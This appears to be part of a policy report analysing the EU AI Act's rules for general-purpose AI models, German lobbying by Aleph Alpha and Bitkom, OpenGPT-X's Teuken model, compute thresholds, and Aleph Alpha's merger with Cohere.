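### What the Act requires of model developers

Under Article 53 of the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, its training and its testing, and give it to the authorities on request;
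- give firms that build the model into their own systems the information they need to understand it and meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of having their works used for training;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if their parameters, architecture and usage information are public. They lose this exemption if they carry systemic risk.

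A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

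Aleph Alpha's models were well below the threshold in 2023. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the largest Luminous model, would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, far more than developers typically used for models of that size at the time.

The duties for GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems and do not appear to have changed those for GPAI models.

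Aleph Alpha got much of what it had asked for. Under the final Act, only providers above the threshold have to assess and reduce broad risks, so the company avoided the part of Article 28b that Andrulis had considered hardest for a small company. But the Act kept the summary of training data, which he had also opposed, and extended it to all training content. The Parliament had wanted it to cover only copyrighted material.

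The three governments got less of what they wanted. They had opposed legal duties for models, a two-tier scheme and immediate sanctions. The Act imposes legal duties in two tiers, but delays the fines. The model card remained mainly as a way to comply. In slides from June 2024, Aleph Alpha's Daniel Sohn listed it among the ways to give customers the information that Article 53 requires (Sohn (2024)).

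Aleph Alpha, one of the few German companies that the rules would supposedly drive out, was fairly relaxed about the deal, unlike Bitkom. In a statement on 12 December, Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed the compromise, although it feared that vague legal terms would harm smaller providers and that stricter rules than elsewhere could put Europe at a disadvantage. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Andrulis later called the Act "fine" and credited significant improvements "on the finish line".

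### How much did the lobbying matter?

Corporate Europe Observatory and its German counterpart LobbyControl think the start-ups were decisive. They count 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha and German ministers or state secretaries from June to November 2023, including some with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Habeck and Wissing. In August Andrulis attended the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg as a guest and met the whole government. LobbyControl also obtained lobbying papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only applications, not models. The German government later took the same position.

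This is good evidence that Aleph Alpha had access, and the company spent little on lobbying to get it. Lobbyregister's *Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2025) lists declared lobbying costs of 30,001 to 40,000 euros for 2023 and the equivalent of about a third of one full-time employee. The register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, so these figures may leave out work in Brussels. They rule out a large campaign in Berlin, though a company doesn't need one to get access when ministers want to meet its founder.

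It is harder to show that the meetings changed the government's mind. The ministry had been worried about American models since at least April, before the period for which the watchdogs counted meetings. Between April and October, lighter model rules seem to have become part of its response. Aleph Alpha may well have contributed to that change, but so may France and the many other companies making the same argument. Microsoft had told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and OpenAI had argued the same before it released ChatGPT, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

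The watchdogs also claim that the start-ups did the "dirty work" of Big Tech. They cite Microsoft's 15-million-euro investment in Mistral, announced in February 2024, and a report by the journalist Luca Bertuzzi that people involved in the talks had noticed the American companies lobbying less towards the end. Both points are about Mistral, and neither shows that Aleph Alpha was acting for anyone else.

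The American companies also disagreed among themselves. In mid-October Google wanted the negotiators to reject the tier for the most advanced models, while Microsoft wanted the Act to cover only the most capable ones. The joint paper was therefore closer to Google's position than to Microsoft's on this point. Microsoft's position also makes it less likely that Microsoft, despite its seat on Bitkom's presidium, was the reason Bitkom rejected a graded scheme in November.

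Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and its partners exaggerated when they said, on the eve of the Parliament's final vote, that corporate influence had left general-purpose AI "largely exempted" from the rules. The December deal looks more like the tiered plan from October than like the joint paper. The clearest loss is outside audits, which the Act does not require. The Parliament's June text was much stricter for ordinary models, but the member states had wanted a softer approach since December 2022, so some of it would probably have been dropped anyway. The lobbying and the joint paper probably weakened the rules somewhat, but they did not stop the EU from regulating models.

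All of this evidence is about Aleph Alpha, Mistral and the American companies, and there is almost nothing comparable on Bitkom. Neither of Corporate Europe Observatory's accounts mentions it, and the ministry's April papers do not name it. For the roundtable, officials turned to the German AI Association and to large companies active in the AI working group of the BDI, the main federation of German industry. Bitkom may still have had some influence, because it had a far bigger lobbying budget than Aleph Alpha and argued for the same approach before the joint paper appeared. Andrulis also sat on Bitkom's presidium while he was meeting ministers, but there is no evidence that he spoke for Bitkom in those meetings.

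Bitkom's own record of lobbying on the details of the model rules starts later, with an entry first made in October 2024. That entry, Lobbyregister's *Konkretisierung des AI Acts auf EU-Ebene* (2026), lists work on the code of practice for GPAI models and on guidelines for interpreting the Act. Aleph Alpha was still lobbying in July 2026, when it registered its interest in an implementation of the Act that protects providers based in Germany, according to Lobbyregister's *praxisnahe und bürokratiearme Umsetzung der Europäischen Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2026).

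## Did regulation hold back Aleph Alpha and OpenGPT-X?

Regulation probably didn't hold them back much. Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build ever-larger language models eleven months before the AI Act's duties for such models took effect, and OpenGPT-X ended four months before they did. Both had far less money and computing power than the leading American developers, and Aleph Alpha also sold very little. But investors and customers can react to rules long before they apply, so the dates alone don't rule out an effect.

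### Aleph Alpha's half a billion dollars

Aleph Alpha announced a funding round of more than 500 million dollars on 6 November 2023, while the Parliament's strict text was still under consideration and twelve days before the joint paper against it. The company's previous round, in 2021, raised 23 million euros, according to Bloomberg's *German Giants Pour Over $500 Million Into AI Startup Aleph Alpha* (2023). If fear of model rules was keeping investors away from German developers, it should have affected the 2023 round.

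Regulation may have held back Aleph Alpha and OpenGPT-X to some extent. The total that Aleph Alpha (2023) announced for its funding round included more than ordinary investment. It also covered a substantial sum for applied research from Ipai, an AI innovation park that co-led the round, as well as commitments to develop business jointly and licences that industrial investors bought in advance. The company did not disclose its valuation or how much money it received for shares, so the round is hard to compare with the sums its rivals raised.

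Poor sales are a simpler explanation than the coming rules for why investors who cared only about returns held back. Aleph Alpha earned less than 1 million euros in 2023, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. A defender of Bitkom could still say that the rules may have deterred these investors, while large German companies paid for research and software they wanted to use.

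In September 2024 Aleph Alpha shifted its focus to PhariaAI, a platform for business software that could also run other companies' models. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that Andrulis explained the shift by saying that building a purely European language model was no longer a viable business. Compliance costs can make a business less viable, so his explanation doesn't rule out regulation as a cause. But he had campaigned against the model rules a year earlier and had good reason to blame them if he thought they were decisive.

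In July 2025 Aleph Alpha told the Commission that it would sign the transparency and copyright chapters of the EU's code of practice, which model providers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. It left out the chapter on systemic risk, in line with its shift to business software, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*. This made little difference to the company, because that chapter covers only the most powerful models and Aleph Alpha no longer planned to build any.

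By then the Schwarz Group, which owns Lidl and more than 20 percent of the company, was gaining influence over strategy and staffing. A former Lidl manager became co-chief executive in August 2025, and Andrulis had to give up his post as chief executive by October. Early in 2026 the company cut around 50 jobs and Andrulis left the company. He soon announced a new AI start-up with the Munich consultancy Roland Berger. Bitkom had warned in 2023 that European experts would take their knowledge elsewhere, but Andrulis seems to have stayed.

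### The merger with Cohere

On 24 April 2026, Aleph Alpha and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models for companies and governments, announced plans to merge. Aleph Alpha's shareholders would get one Cohere share for every nine of their own, and The Decoder put the combined company's value at about 20 billion dollars. The Schwarz Group promised Cohere 500 million euros in structured financing, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026).

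Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed their merger agreement on 16 September, subject to regulatory approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). Neither appears to have announced since then that the merger has closed. The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). In late October, the Schwarz Group led a new funding round in which Cohere sought up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, about 4.7 billion euros. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* describes the merger as effectively a takeover.

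Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported on 3 October that the Heidelberg company had presented Kolibri, a specialised language model for public administration and industry. The Commission had gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models two months earlier. A specialised model may fall outside the GPAI rules, but the AI Act had evidently not stopped Aleph Alpha from developing models.

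### What OpenGPT-X built

OpenGPT-X ended on 31 March 2025, three months later than first planned, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *OpenGPT-X*. It ended because its fixed term ran out, and it had delivered its model by then.

*Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 6 trillion tokens in all 24 official EU languages. About 42 percent of the tokens were English. The team had planned to stop at 3 trillion but doubled the amount, noting that Meta had trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion.

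They compared Teuken with other small models on four tests, which cover science questions, common sense, truthful answers and broad knowledge. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the versions tuned to follow instructions. The first three columns are averages over all four tests.

| Model | 21 European languages | Six large languages | German | Broad knowledge only, 21 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
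| Teuken-7B | 57.0 | 59.8 | 58.8 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 56.3 | 62.3 | 59.1 | 57.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.7 | 61.3 | 58.4 | 49.1 |
| Pharia-1 7B (Aleph Alpha) | 41.7 | 58.0 | 56.7 | 36.6 |

Teuken came first across the 21 languages because it did well in those with fewer speakers, such as Estonian and Slovak. It was behind Meta's model in the widely spoken languages and far behind it in broad knowledge, and the team also found it weak at mathematics and coding. This is a respectable result for a publicly funded project, but the models compared were all small, and Teuken was never close to the best models of its time.

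The first column puts Aleph Alpha's Pharia-1 at a disadvantage because it was built for only seven languages. But even in German, Pharia-1 scored slightly below models that anyone could download from Meta and Mistral. Customers might still have paid Aleph Alpha for support, explanations or control over where the model ran, but they had little reason to pay for the model itself. That fits Andrulis's explanation for the change of course.

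Deutsche Telekom built Teuken into a chatbot product for companies. The government gave a successor, Soofi, 20 million euros until July 2026, according to heise online's *Soofi*. According to L3S's *soofi*, the project's partners include Fraunhofer IAIS and the German AI Association, which had both worked on OpenGPT-X, and they justified the project by saying that Europe lacked a model large enough for industry to build on. Public funding for German models therefore rose after the AI Act passed, from less than 5 million euros a year to 20 million for about one year.

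Soofi says its first model, Soofi S, has 30 billion parameters and was trained on 27 trillion tokens, mostly in German and English. It was testing the model with industrial partners before a general release. At the end of July 2026, a public chatbot was due within weeks, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Deutscher KI-Chatbot "Soofi" soll bald an den Start gehen* (2026).

### Which duties would Teuken face?

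By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training Teuken took about

6 × 7 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 operations.

The AI Act's systemic-risk threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, 40 times what it took to train OpenGPT-X's Teuken model. Teuken used about 812,000 hours of GPU time on a supercomputer in Jülich with 3,744 GPUs, the chips that train models. At the same efficiency, a model at the threshold would have needed the whole machine for about a year. The team never had more than 1,024 GPUs at once, and it found that training became more prone to hardware failures once it used more than 64. So a shortage of computing power kept the project well below the level at which the Act's heavier duties apply.

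A new model like Teuken would face only the ordinary duties for GPAI models. The version for commercial use has an open-source licence, which would probably exempt it from the two documentation duties. Its developers would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. They have already published some of the information required for the summary, including the share of each language and the dates of the web data. The improved version 0.6 bars commercial use, so it probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption. Teuken itself, as an older model, has until August 2027 to comply.

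Training Pharia-1, which has 7 billion parameters, on 4.7 trillion tokens took about 2 × 10^23 floating-point operations. Soofi S stays below 5 × 10^24 even counting all of its parameters, and the true figure is lower because the model uses only some of them for each token. The threshold could affect later models. Soofi's original goal was a model with 100 billion parameters, which would reach 1.6 × 10^25 and face the heavier duties if it used all of them for every token and trained on as much data as Soofi S.

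### Compliance costs and legal uncertainty

Bitkom's side can argue that the rules hurt developers before they took effect. In 2023, investors and customers considering multi-year contracts had to guess what the rules would require of a model developer by 2026. If they expected heavy obligations, the developer lost funding or sales immediately.

Some evidence for this comes from firms that have to apply the Act. For *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) held 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025, and also ran a workshop. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment technology company, told them that many users hesitated to deploy AI because they might later turn out to be breaking the rules, and that this reduced investment in European foundational research. Tiplu, which makes medical software, had seen tenders that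 required a product to meet all present and future laws. Customers also tended to trust large providers such as Microsoft to comply, so a company like Aleph Alpha could lose sales even if it complied perfectly.

Interviewees also reported growing scepticism among investors. These are impressions, however, and Zerhusen added that her company was not losing deals over the issue. The German AI Association supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks, so firms that share its worries may be overrepresented. Civil society groups disagreed with the companies. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, for example, pointed out that nobody yet knew how the rules would work in practice.

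Most complaints from the companies interviewed were about high-risk systems and overlaps with other laws, such as the one on medical devices. On GPAI models, they mainly worried about who is responsible once a firm has fine-tuned somebody else's model. That is a real problem for firms that build on others' models, as Aleph Alpha came to do, but it doesn't explain why Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models a year before the interviews.

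There appears to be no published estimate of what the GPAI duties cost a developer. As a very rough guess, suppose they require two full-time employees at 100,000 euros a year each. That total of 200,000 euros is less than 1 percent of the 28 million euros Aleph Alpha had raised by May 2023, but more than a fifth of its revenue that year. The same cost would be negligible for OpenAI. So Bitkom's side is right that fixed costs weigh more on small firms, but a cost of this size would not decide whether a company can train a leading model. Bitkom's warnings in 2023 were mostly about the Parliament's version, which would have cost more, perhaps several times more.

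The timing suggests that strict rules were not Aleph Alpha's main obstacle. If they had been, its prospects should have improved after December 2023, when negotiators dropped the broadest duties for models of its size, but it stopped competing in large language models nine months later. Uncertainty about the rules is harder to rule out as a cause. Andrulis had complained about it more than about strictness, and the code of practice meant to reduce it was not published until July 2025.

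Fines cannot have caused the 2024 decision, and the cost of complying can have played only a small part. Some customers or investors may have walked away in 2023 because of what they expected from regulation, but none seem to have said so publicly.

### Money, computing power and customers

Lack of capital explains more of the German developers' difficulties than regulation does. When Aleph Alpha announced its funding round, Amazon had already committed 4 billion dollars to Anthropic, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic was in talks to raise up to 2 billion more. The leading American developers spent such sums on researchers, chips and data centres. Even Cohere struggled to keep pace with them, as Goldman (2026) wrote in *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers*.

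Germany is still trying to close the gap in computing power. In October 2026 the government announced a deal with the American chipmaker Nvidia, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of euros, to bring more chips to the country. Researchers quoted in Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026), *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, thought the deal was sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software.

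The Teuken team also lacked experience. In small trials, it got its best results with a different training algorithm from the one it used in the full run, and with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) four times as high. For the full run, it copied the learning rate of Meta's Llama 2 "due to our inexperience at training at this scale". There is less evidence on whether Aleph Alpha lacked talent.

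Mistral is the best counterexample to the idea that regulation caused the shortage of capital, since it faced the same law and still raised large sums. Its first round brought in 113 million dollars in 2023, when it also faced the strict draft. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led a 2-billion-dollar round that valued Mistral at 14 billion. A year later Mistral raised another 3 billion euros at a valuation of more than 21 billion, according to 中财网. It had also signed the code of practice.

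Mistral might have raised even more without the AI Act, and a burden that slows every European developer equally would not show up in a comparison between two of them. Cohere offers a comparison from outside the EU, although the Act covers its European sales. It was founded in the same year as Aleph Alpha and seeks the same kind of customer. By 2025 it was valued at just under 7 billion dollars, which on its own would fit Bitkom's argument. But Mistral, four years younger and based in Paris, was worth twice as much that September. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, but being in the EU does not seem to explain the difference between Aleph Alpha and the other two.

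Cohere is also setting up a second headquarters in Berlin, the opposite of what Bitkom predicted. Aleph Alpha's contracts with the German digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg were a major attraction, according to The Decoder. The German government plans to be an anchor customer and to favour sovereign AI when it buys. If Aleph Alpha had had buyers like these in 2021, it might have had more to show investors than research money and advance licences.

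### Does a company run from Canada count as sovereign?

Cohere's models offer sovereignty if that means control over data and operations, because customers can run them on their own machines or in STACKIT, the Schwarz Group's German cloud. Christian Müller, who helps run the group's technology arm, defines sovereignty similarly, as strategic freedom of choice, systems that work together and holding the keys to one's own data.

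If it means being able to build the technology oneself, the answer is much less clear. Heidelberg will remain a central research site, so some of the skills will stay in Germany. But the larger partner is Canadian, and its chief executive will decide which models to train and where. Some of the profits will stay in Europe through the Schwarz Group's stake, as Andrulis had wanted, but the Canadian government and Nvidia are also investors.

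Bitkom's definition of digital sovereignty includes capabilities, choice and, since 2026, safety from blackmail. Cohere gives German buyers another choice, and a Canadian supplier probably exposes them to less political pressure than an American one. When it signed the merger agreement, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". Their value depends on whether they would let Germany keep using and developing the models if Cohere were sold or the Canadian government changed course. They would not protect Germany against a cut in the supply of American chips.
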